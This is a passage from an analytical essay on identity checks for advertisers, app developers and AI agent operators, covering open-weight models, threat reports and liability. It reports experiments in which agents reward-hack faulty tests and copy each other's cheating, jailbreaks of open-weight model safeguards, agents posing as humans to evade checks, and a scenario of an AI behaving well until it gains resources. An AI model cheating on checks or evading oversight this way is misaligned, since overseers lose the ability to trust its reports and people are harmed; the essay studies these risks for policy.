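Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation over the past year had reduced ads for investment scams by 96% and ads that impersonate someone by 94%. Both drops are far larger than the 29% drop in Meta's tests. But Taiwan had also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platforms, opened a portal where citizens could report fraud, and partnered with private companies to detect scams.

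The 96% and the 29% probably don't measure the same thing, since Meta tested the immediate effect and the ministry's figure covers a year. If they did measure the same kind of ad, verification would have removed 29 of every 100 ads and everything else 67. The heavy fines may also have made Meta more careful about ads from advertisers who had passed the check. The ministry's figures are evidence for the whole set of measures, and they count only ads in Taiwan.

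Meta found in one analysis that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. Some of that difference must come from honest businesses being more willing to show their documents. Even without any unverified advertisers, the verified ones would have remained a substantial source of bad ads.

Regulators' own measurements can also mislead them. In Japan, Meta staff identified the keywords people used to look for scams in the company's public ad library, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Meta avoided a verification rule in Japan and later used the tactic in other markets, including the United States, India and Brazil. Reuters does not list Taiwan among those markets. Still, a regulator that judges an identity rule by searching for bad ads should choose its searches at random and keep them secret.

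### What universal checks would cost Meta

Meta estimated that it could introduce universal verification in any country in less than six weeks. Doing so everywhere would cost about $2 billion, and blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to 4.8% of total revenue. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that is about $7.9 billion a year. According to the documents, Meta decided to take a "reactive only" approach, accepting universal verification only where the law required it.

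Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, disputed that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation. He called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it worked best alongside other tools with a higher impact. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year, and that removing scam ads from the library also removes them from the platforms. Meta's own figure of a 29% cut in scam ads supports his view that verification is not enough alone, but a cut of that size is still worth having if the ads don't simply appear elsewhere.

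Meta has since moved towards wider checks. In March 2026 it set a target of getting 90% of its advertising revenue from verified advertisers by the end of the year, up from 70% (Meta, 2026). It said the remaining 10% would come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop.

It is unclear whether Meta will reach the target, and it does not appear to have published a newer revenue share. Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Meta's policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan said 50% of advertisers were verified. The director may have meant Meta's advertisers worldwide or only some of them. Verified advertisers could also account for much more than half of revenue, because large advertisers spend more and Meta has focused on verifying some of those.

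A verification target based on revenue leaves more room for fraud than it appears to. PPC Land (2026) cites an earlier Reuters report that Meta had internally projected that it would earn about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta disputes parts of that account. If the projection was about right, all of that revenue could fit within the 10% that remains unverified, so the target's effect on fraud depends heavily on how well Meta identifies low-risk businesses.

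Pressure to extend advertiser verification is growing. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) listed advertiser verification among the ways Meta could address scam ads. The Commission also faulted Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in large volumes, often automatically. Meta rejects the preliminary findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still contest them before any fine. An EU-wide requirement would close 27 countries to unverified advertisers at once. Meta's software would then have fewer places to send those advertisers' ads, though most of the world would remain open to them.

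### Android developers

Google has begun a similar experiment with Android app developers. Google (2025) originally planned to require that, from September 2026, any app installed on a certified Android device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand come from a verified developer. The launch on 30 September was narrower. According to Google's *Android developer verification*, the first phase covers installations from seven app stores, including those run by Google, Samsung and Xiaomi.

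People can still install apps from unregistered developers, but *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google has deliberately made this more laborious. The extra steps protect people who install a harmful app without thinking, but they would do less for someone whom a fraudster talks through the process on the phone.

No results appear to be available yet, after little more than two months. Researchers could still use the staged launch to make a useful comparison between the four countries and their neighbours, but they have little time because the scheme starts to expand worldwide in January 2027 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). They would need to count harmful apps in the neighbouring countries, as well as those that arrive through the more laborious route or under a stolen developer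 account.

### What determines how much misuse moves

Displacement was nearly total for .cn because a spam link works equally well with any domain ending. In the formula, the share of the gain lost by moving (d) was close to zero, and .ru was the next cheapest ending. There were 1,591 endings in July 2024, so spammers still have plenty of choice if one becomes more expensive or tightens its rules.

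Displacement should be smaller when a misuser needs something available only where the check applies. Liu and colleagues suggest that spammers transferred eNom addresses only when they had invested in them, for example by getting them to rank highly in search results, and abandoned the rest. An ad that impersonates a Taiwanese celebrity would be much less convincing to viewers in Brazil, so such ads could be harder to displace than generic offers of easy money, although Meta's published results don't separate the two.

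For AI agents, it therefore matters where the check happens. A fraudster who needs a model to write persuasive emails can probably use one from another company, just as the spammers could use another ending. But fake hotel reviews are useful only on the sites where people choose hotels. If a large booking site checks who is behind each reviewer, someone running many reviewing agents can buy identities or give up, but would achieve very little by posting the same reviews on an obscure site.

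An identity check by model companies would therefore need much wider coverage than one by a booking site. This is more realistic than a common rule for every web address ending because there are only a few leading model suppliers, but operators could still avoid the check by running a model on their own computers.

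## Open-weight models as the route without an identity check

The spammers who gave up .cn addresses still had to buy addresses from somebody. An operator who gives up a model company's service may not need another supplier, because they can download an open-weight model, run it on a computer they control and have agent software send its requests there. The model's developer never sees those requests, so it has no account to suspend and no customer's name to give to a victim.

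The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that bans, monitoring and filters all depend on controlling access to the model, so developers permanently lose these options once they publish its weights. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. Checking identities before the download wouldn't help much, since one person who passed could share the weights with everyone else.

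The fifth premise therefore depends on how much worse the downloaded model is. The formula for an operator's choice represents this as d, the share of the gain the operator loses by moving to it.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a capability index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed closed models by 177 days.

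Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published its files on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so release-day figures understate how far behind users of these models usually are.

Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first five months of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* put the gap at 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests may be a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar tasks.

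In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with that of closed models. AISI had earlier found a gap of 4 to 7 months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with a model almost seven months older. The gap may therefore be wider for long tasks, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had few simulated networks.

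A few months can also make a large difference when closed models improve suddenly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

### What an operator loses by moving

A lag in months doesn't translate directly into d, because the loss depends on the task. Suppose a scam earns 100 with the best closed model and 98 with a downloaded one. Then d is 0.02, and if setting up the downloaded model costs 5, moving costs 2 + 5 = 7. Staying cost 35 in the earlier example, so the scammer moves.

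Suppose an intruder's attacks would earn only 30 with the downloaded model, so d is 0.7 and the price of moving is 75. The intruder would rather stay and risk punishment. But if the check excludes them altogether, they will move, because 75 is less than the 100 they stand to gain, so the check makes them less successful but doesn't stop them.

For openly harmful requests, d may even be negative, because closed models refuse more of them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques did not work on safeguarded Claude models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology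 tasks. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but AISI had a similar result with another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro. When the model refused a task, AISI only had to ask again a few times.

Some offenders thus have a reason to prefer a downloaded model even where nobody asks for a passport.

### Hardware, price and skill

The largest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, and that its files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so with the same compression it would need about 160 gigabytes. That is still too much for most home computers, but a small company could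 afford suitable hardware. People with a consumer graphics card have to use less capable models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for such cards matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

Operators can also rent a computer or pay a company that hosts the model. A government could require those companies to identify their customers, which would at least cover people who want the largest models. But Z.ai's licence lets anyone host GLM-5.3, so a persistent customer could probably find a host that doesn't check identity, just as persistent customers can find company-formation firms that don't.

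Moving to an open-weight model may also save money. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi as Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. AISI estimated that one attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

Skill is a bigger obstacle for some crimes. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 of computing each. If a victim loaded a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) points out that a real attacker would still have to set up that page and get people to visit it. But agents can increasingly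 do that work too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that anyone can now download software that reproduces much of the set-up behind a suspected state-sponsored campaign the company documented in 2025.

Most of these are one-time costs. They may deter someone who wants to send a single abusive message, but an organised group can spread them over thousands of agents.

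### When one developer holds back

Developers can raise d by making their open-weight models worse at harmful work. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The released model still did much better than the previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%.

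The same test gave 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from DeepSeek. One developer's restraint can't lower the best score available to an offender below that of the next best model, so Moonshot's decision lowered it by 4.8 percentage points rather than 9.5.

### What the companies' threat reports show

Many offenders still use closed models, even if downloaded ones are cheap, permissive and only months behind. Anthropic's report covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, involving suspected state groups, extortionists, spyware makers and others. The offenders used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models in these cases, except in one that involved distillation.

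Offenders could do serious damage without the strongest models. One group used AI agents for nearly all of the work of breaking into a software supplier and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AISI's results suggest that an open-weight model could now do at least some of what Opus did in these cases. Anthropic credits its safeguards for the absence of hacking with Fable and Mythos, but offenders may also have been satisfied with weaker models.

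Distillers, by contrast, have little use for an outdated model. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The reports also show banned users coming back. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes offenders who register accounts automatically, exploit free trials and replace accounts as they lose them. In one of Anthropic's cases, attackers instead stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

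This persistence doesn't show that open-weight models are a poor substitute, because banned users don't need one while new accounts are cheap, as the trade in resold accounts suggests they are. Strict identity checks would make returning more expensive and a downloaded model more attractive by comparison. Offenders' behaviour under today's weak checks is therefore a poor guide to how many would switch to open-weight models under strict ones.

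A more basic limitation of the reports is that companies see only their own users. If a banned user doesn't reappear, the company can't tell whether they gave up, returned unnoticed or downloaded a model. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable and describes them as atypical, so we can't use them to estimate how common each kind of misuse is.

Google can see slightly more because it also investigates break-ins. It found criminals preparing to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a tool for administering computer systems. Based on the style of their code, Google has high confidence that an AI model helped them, but it doesn't believe the model was its own, Gemini. It is not known whether the criminals used a competitor's service or a downloaded model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects more attacks run entirely on private computers with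 open-weight models. Testing this forecast will require evidence from victims' systems and seized computers rather than from model companies.

### Access programmes and the value of a delay

Ordinary scams and spam only require a model to write plausible messages and answer replies. Open-weight models already do this well, so an identity check at a model company will mostly move this misuse to them. The most demanding attacks may require capabilities that only the newest closed models have. A check can prevent those attacks until an open-weight model has them too.

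Identity-gated access programmes are built around this delay. A company gives its most dangerous capabilities only to organisations it has vetted, and other customers get a more restricted model or none. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and offered it to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register to use their models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

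The head start was short. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues concluded that, like Mythos Preview, it was strong at building complete attacks without human help. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also had a programme that gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The programme lasted two weeks before Z.ai published the model's files.

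In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless. He is right that the restriction couldn't last, but a delay of a few months is useful if defenders spend it repairing software. How useful depends on how quickly repairs reach users, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. The Firefox attacks built by Ament and colleagues relied on fixes that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published but not yet delivered to users.

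Lambert doubts that the delay prevented much harm. A few weeks before his October post, he wrote that little seemed to have changed since GLM-5.3's release and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. After a series of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stood by this but said he was nervous about it. However, the calm after GLM-5.3 may have been partly because defenders had already had months to use Mythos to find flaws, so it doesn't show what would have happened without that head start.

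A similar programme for biology would limit detailed help with dangerous organisms to vetted researchers. SaferAI's tests put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind on biology as well, so the delay might be about as short. That delay would probably also be less useful, since vaccines take longer to develop and distribute than software updates. But an attacker also needs materials and a laboratory, and suppliers can check a customer's identity whichever model the customer used.

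Some people also lie to get into access programmes. Anthropic named security research programmes, educational accounts and start-ups among the routes that fraudsters most often used to set up accounts, and has strengthened verification for all three. But a programme with a few hundred members can investigate each of them much more thoroughly than a service with millions of customers can.

### Checking where the agent acts

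A check at the point of action, such as a bank, marketplace or social platform, applies to an agent whichever model it runs on. The operator can download a model but can't download a bank's customers. How much this helps depends on whether the misuse has to pass through a service that can refuse it:

| Misuse | Check at the model company | Check where the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews on a booking site | The operator switches to a downloaded model | Each reviewing account needs an identity, which the operator may have to rent |
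| A scam paid by bank transfer | The operator switches to a downloaded model | The bank knows who holds the receiving account, though that person may be a front |
| An attack on someone's reputation on the operator's own website | The operator switches to a downloaded model | No platform has to approve the post |
| A break-in through a newly found software flaw | Attackers may have to wait for open-weight models to catch up | The intruder never signs up |

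The two kinds of check therefore partly complement each other. Access programmes are most useful against break-ins, where the victim gets no chance to ask for identification. For fake reviews and fraud, the marketplace or bank is the better place for a check.

Point-of-action checks have trouble with agents that pass as human users. An agent can click and type in an ordinary web browser as a person would, and it can omit the kind of signature that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent attaches to its requests. If a marketplace requires a verified operator for each agent but lets humans join with a phone number, an operator can register the agent as a human and reach the same buyers. The phone verification costs perhaps ten cents, so in the formula d is zero and c' is ten cents. The misuse has moved to the human sign-up page on the same site, so the rule for agents is only as strong as the rule for humans.

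The marketplace can look for signs of automation. MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of unbroken activity would have been easy to spot, but an operator who wants to hide an agent can have it stop at night. Google describes a more convincing disguise, Android malware called PROMPTSPY, which sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model that works out where to tap. The malware then imitates the taps, and it can replay the victim's PIN or unlock pattern. This would look to a bank like a verified customer using their own phone.

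Anthropic reports that a group it links to Russian espionage connected automated browsers to victims' WhatsApp accounts as companion devices. The group turned off read receipts so the victims wouldn't notice it copying their conversations.

A service can remove the advantage of posing as a human by checking the identity of every account holder, as banks already do. An undeclared agent at a bank still acts through a customer's account, which the bank can freeze without working out whether a person or a program gave the order. A social platform that wanted the same protection would have to ask all its human users for identification because some accounts belong to agents.

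## Whether accountability holds when one person runs many agents

The sixth premise is that naming someone leads to consequences, even when many agents are acting. For that to happen, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to an account and work out whether the account holder was really in control. A court then has to find that person at fault, and the authorities have to be able to reach them or their money.

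### The chance of punishment

The following figures are illustrative guesses. Suppose people notice half of all harmful acts by agents, and investigators can trace 80% of those acts to an account when operators are verified. In 60% of the traced cases, the account holder is the right person and is at fault. The rest include hijacked agents and rented identities. Suppose also that authorities are able to punish 30% of the people at fault. The chance that a harmful act leads to punishment is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 7.2%.

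Without verification, suppose investigators can trace only 20% of the acts that people notice. The total falls to 1.8%. Verification therefore quadruples the risk, but about 93% of harmful acts still go unpunished. The next table shows what would happen if one link became perfect and the others stayed the same:

| Link that becomes perfect | Chance of punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2% |
| Traced to an account | 9.0% |
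| Right person and at fault | 12.0% |
| Noticed | 14.4% |
| Within reach | 24.0% |

Reaching offenders across borders would now help most, but identity checks do nothing to make that easier. Better tracing would help least, because verification has already improved it.

Leaving aside the cost of access, an operator who stands to gain 100 and has a 7.2% chance of being caught would have to expect a penalty of about 1,390 for the risk to outweigh the gain. Without verification, the penalty would have to be about 5,560. Both are many times the gain, and Nagin's reviews suggest that severe penalties are a poor substitute for a high chance of being caught.

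Repeated offences give investigators more chances to catch an operator. In the example, an operator within reach faces a 24% risk of punishment per act with verification and 6% without. If the acts are otherwise independent, the risk of being punished at least once over ten acts is 94% with verification and 46% without. An operator who is out of reach faces no risk of punishment, however many acts they commit.

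### Small harms spread over many agents

An operator with many agents can keep each harm too small to pursue. Suppose 100 agents overcharge a total of 10,000 people by $20 each. The operator makes $200,000, but no victim has lost enough to justify paying for a lawyer, and many won't notice.

If 1% of the victims complain, the service receives one complaint about each of 100 agents, which looks like ordinary customer dissatisfaction. A service that knows the agents belong to one person sees 100 complaints about that person. The 7.2% figure leaves out this benefit of verification because it assumes that people notice the same share of harm with or without verification. The service can also link the agents to one operator without knowing the operator's legal name.

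### Agents that start other agents

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's models and sends out cheap open-source agents to test nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. The agents that tested the networks no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

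The FBI easily finds the user in this story, but nothing shows what the user did wrong beyond tapping "Yes", or whose agent made the decision. Participants in a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) warned of a "traceability crisis" for the same reason: agents work across tools and organisations, and each handover can hide who is behind the work.

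If each handover preserves the operator's details in the records 95% of the time, the chance of a complete trail after ten handovers is about 60%. An identity check on the first agent's operator therefore needs to be paired with a rule that every agent that agent starts must carry a credential leading back to the same person.

### Harm that no operator intended

Agents can also pick up bad conduct from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Its instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy the test and required it to report a task it couldn't complete.

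Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest work. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the first of two problems, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later.

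Neighbours in a network may behave alike for reasons other than copying, but Vaid also ran experiments that changed only what an agent saw. Among agents running the same model as those in the networks, seeing a single cheat marked as accepted raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

The effect varied greatly with the task and the model. On the second network problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating spreads among agents in ordinary use.

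Suppose each agent in such a network belonged to a different verified operator. A perfect register would show who ran every agent that cheated, but each operator could truthfully say they had forbidden it. The first agent to cheat only submitted some bad code, which the other agents then copied, so its operator is not clearly more to blame than the rest.

The register would also leave out whoever runs the shared workspace, the party best placed to prevent the harm. Vaid recommends that the system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach other agents before then. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent.

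### What counts as fault

How often investigators can show fault depends on the legal standard:

| Standard | What makes the operator liable | Difficulty with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The operator meant to cause the harm | A vague instruction such as "grow my following" proves little |
| Negligence | The operator took too little care to prevent foreseeable harm | The operator may not have been able to foresee what the agent would do |
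| Strict liability | The operator's agent caused the harm | Careful operators pay too |
| Vicarious liability | The agent did wrong while working under the operator's control | An AI agent is not an employee, and the operator may not control how it works |

Negligence looks like the natural standard for careless operators, but *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, many of which its user could not have foreseen. This makes negligence hard to prove, but it should get easier as the risks become better known. For example, an operator who has read Vaid's results will find it harder to claim that nobody could have expected agents in a shared workspace to copy each other's cheating.

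Vicarious liability makes employers answer for wrongs their staff commit at work, so applying it to agents would avoid the question of what the operator foresaw. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this kind of liability depends on control over how the work is done as well as over the result. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that the comparison with employees fails because an AI's autonomy weakens that control. Others would keep the comparison and make liability strict. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes Lior's proposal, under which several parties, such as the developer and the company using the agent, could be liable together, and hackers would bear much of the burden after a security breach.

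Strict liability, which removes the need to prove fault, would matter most for accidents. If the 60% in the earlier example combines a 75% chance of finding the right person with an 80% chance that this person is at fault, strict liability would raise the chance of punishment only from 7.2% to 9%. But if the operator is at fault in just 10% of cases, as might happen when agents copy each other, it would raise the chance from 0.9% to 9%. *Acting with AI* (2026) favours a fault-based approach but concedes that strict liability compensates victims better when there is no evidence of how the person and the AI worked together.

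Lawyers disagree about how well existing law would handle harm from AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of English lawyers, concluded in July 2026 that English law can largely do so without special legislation, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The taskforce's statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. Ashurst, a law firm, notes that an earlier version acknowledged that fault is hard to establish when an AI system's workings are opaque. A victim may therefore have a valid claim but be unable to prove it.

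American commentators are more doubtful. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, but that experts say US law may not cover agents that go rogue. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for changes that would make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds that the most important gaps are in the liability of model developers. Senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers as well as users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

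Suing a company has a practical advantage over suing an operator, because the victim already knows who the company is and doesn't need a register of operators. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) quotes the court's view that the summaries are an expression of Google's own business.

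### Operators who cannot pay

A victim can win in court and still collect very little. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses defendants whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. They therefore take too many risks and too little care.

Suppose an unsupervised agent has a 10% chance each year of causing $100,000 of harm. Supervising it takes time worth $2,500 and reduces the chance to 4%. Supervision is worthwhile because it prevents an average of $6,000 of harm. But under strict liability, an operator who has only $30,000 can't lose more than that, so supervision saves them an average of 6% of $30,000, or $1,800. That is less than supervision costs, so the operator doesn't do it.

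Shavell finds that negligence works better here. Under negligence, an operator who takes proper care owes nothing even if harm occurs, so spending $2,500 on supervision removes an expected loss of $3,000 (10% of $30,000). In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) dispute that negligence generally has this advantage, whether the problem is that defendants can't pay or that victims are reluctant to sue.

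Running more agents removes the advantage of supervising them in this example, because they all put the same $30,000 at risk. Supervising five agents costs $12,500. Leaving all five unsupervised carries a 41% chance of losing the $30,000, an expected loss of about $12,300, so the operator does better by supervising none of them. With 100 unsupervised agents, the expected harm is $1 million a year, but the operator still can't lose more than $30,000. Verifying the operator's identity makes them easier to sue but doesn't increase the amount they can pay.

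### A company for every group of agents

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that identified humans would own and AI agents would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits. It is meant to solve two problems, which they call thin and thick identity. Thin identity means linking an AI's action to a responsible human, much as a verified-operator requirement does. Thick identity means separating copies and helpers into units with stable goals, so that the law can reward or penalise the AI agents themselves.

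The system would work as follows:

1. An owner registers the A-corp in a public registry and gives a managing agent its secret digital key.
2. The manager issues limited, revocable tokens to other agents. One might allow an agent to read network settings, and another to spend up to $100.
3. Before dealing with an agent, a business checks the token against the registry. If the action exceeds the agent's permission, the check fails.
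4. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the signatures back to the A-corp and its owner.

In the story about the home network, investigators wouldn't need to decide whether the 17 copies were one agent or 17. Any action taken with a valid token would count as the A-corp's, and the A-corp couldn't defend itself by blaming a particular copy. Arbel and colleagues propose eventually making registration compulsory for agents that take significant actions, and requiring businesses to check for it. The business wouldn't normally learn the owner's name, just as a shop can accept a payment card when only the bank has the holder's full details.

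The case for thick identity rests on the prediction that the managers of an A-corp will avoid conduct that could make it lose money or computing power, because AI agents need both for whatever they are trying to do. Managers would also give wide powers only to agents that share their goals, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues respond to the objection that this treats software as human by saying that the prediction requires only goal-directed behaviour, not feelings.

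The prediction is plausible but largely untested. One of Vaid's experiments gives it limited support. When agents read that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalised the agent responsible, the share that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Most still cheated, but they had no resources of their own at stake, so an A-corp might do better.

Arbel and colleagues also consider the objection that an AI could behave well until it had accumulated enough resources to cause serious harm. They answer that authorities could see and confiscate an A-corp's assets, whereas an AI without an A-corp would look for resources in less visible ways. They also address the worry that A-corps might come to control much of the economy, replying that governments could tax them and voters could restrict them.

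Limited liability is a more immediate problem for deterring human misuse. Owners would normally risk only what they had put into the A-corp. A fraudster could put in just $1,000, and the operator with $30,000 could protect most of that money. Arbel and colleagues note that courts can hold owners personally liable when a company has too little money or serves as a cover for fraud, and they are open to stronger liability if experience shows it is needed. But holding owners personally liable again requires getting them before a court, which is difficult.

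As described earlier, fraudsters could also hire people to pose as owners, and agents could avoid the registry by passing as humans.

### Deposits, insurance and revocation

A service could penalize misuse without a court by demanding a deposit for each agent and keeping it if the agent causes harm. Because the service already holds the money, it can collect the penalty wherever the operator lives. In the earlier example, the service notices and traces 40% of harmful acts (0.5 × 0.8), so a $100 deposit costs offenders an average of $40 per act if they have to replace a lost deposit before continuing. A fine with a 7.2% chance of being imposed would have to be about $556 to cost as much on average.

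Deposits also grow with the number of agents, unlike an operator's assets, and a service can take them from people whose names it doesn't know. But in the example, 40% of the account holders who lost a deposit would be the wrong people or not at fault. Deposits exclude people who can't afford them, too. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) raises this problem for any rule that requires people to have a certain amount of money before taking part in a risky activity.

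Compulsory insurance requires less money in advance. For the agent in the supervision example, a fair premium would be $10,000 a year without supervision and $4,000 with it. The $6,000 saving exceeds the $2,500 cost of supervision, so the operator has a reason to supervise however many agents they run. Under Shavell's condition, this works only if the insurer can observe how much care the operator takes. If it can't, supervision won't lower the premium, and a fully insured operator no longer fears losing their own money. Agents may be easier to observe than most human activities, because an insurer could ask for logs of their permissions and of the actions a person approved.

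*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes making an agent's human sponsor fully liable at first, then gradually relying more on insurance and deposits. It treats the tight control that liable sponsors would keep over their agents as a drawback, but when the goal is to prevent misuse, that control is the reason to impose liability. Insurance is also better suited to accidents than to fraud, since a fraudster can lie to the insurer.

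A registry or service can revoke an operator's credential within minutes, and every agent that depends on that credential loses access at once. But the registry or service may be slow to act, like the certificate authorities described earlier.

### Banning the person

The best reply to the 7.2% figure is that identifying people can help a platform a great deal even if no court ever punishes them, provided the platform can ban a person and not just an account.

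Suppose someone commits one harmful act a week, and the platform notices and traces 40% of them. It will ban the account after 2.5 acts on average. If a new account costs ten cents, the offender returns after each ban and commits 52 acts in a year. Banning the person instead of the account keeps the yearly total to about 2.5 acts. This cuts the offender's harmful acts on this platform by about 95%, and it works equally well if the offender is in another country.

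Banned offenders can return by renting another identity, but this costs more than opening an unverified account. If a rented identity costs $30 and lasts for 2.5 acts of misuse on average, each act costs $12, compared with four cents when accounts cost ten cents. The higher cost would end most spam but not high-value fraud. A ban also comes too late when a single act does all the damage, and it doesn't compensate anyone.

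A platform that wants these benefits needs one-per-person credentials, but it doesn't need legal names. It must also be able to tell when credentials from different issuers belong to the same person. The ban must also cover accounts that claim to be human and companies the banned person controls, because otherwise an operator could return by registering a new firm.

A ban also matters little to someone who has good alternatives to the platform. Several platforms could make a ban matter more by sharing a list of banned people, but one platform's mistake would then exclude someone from all of them.

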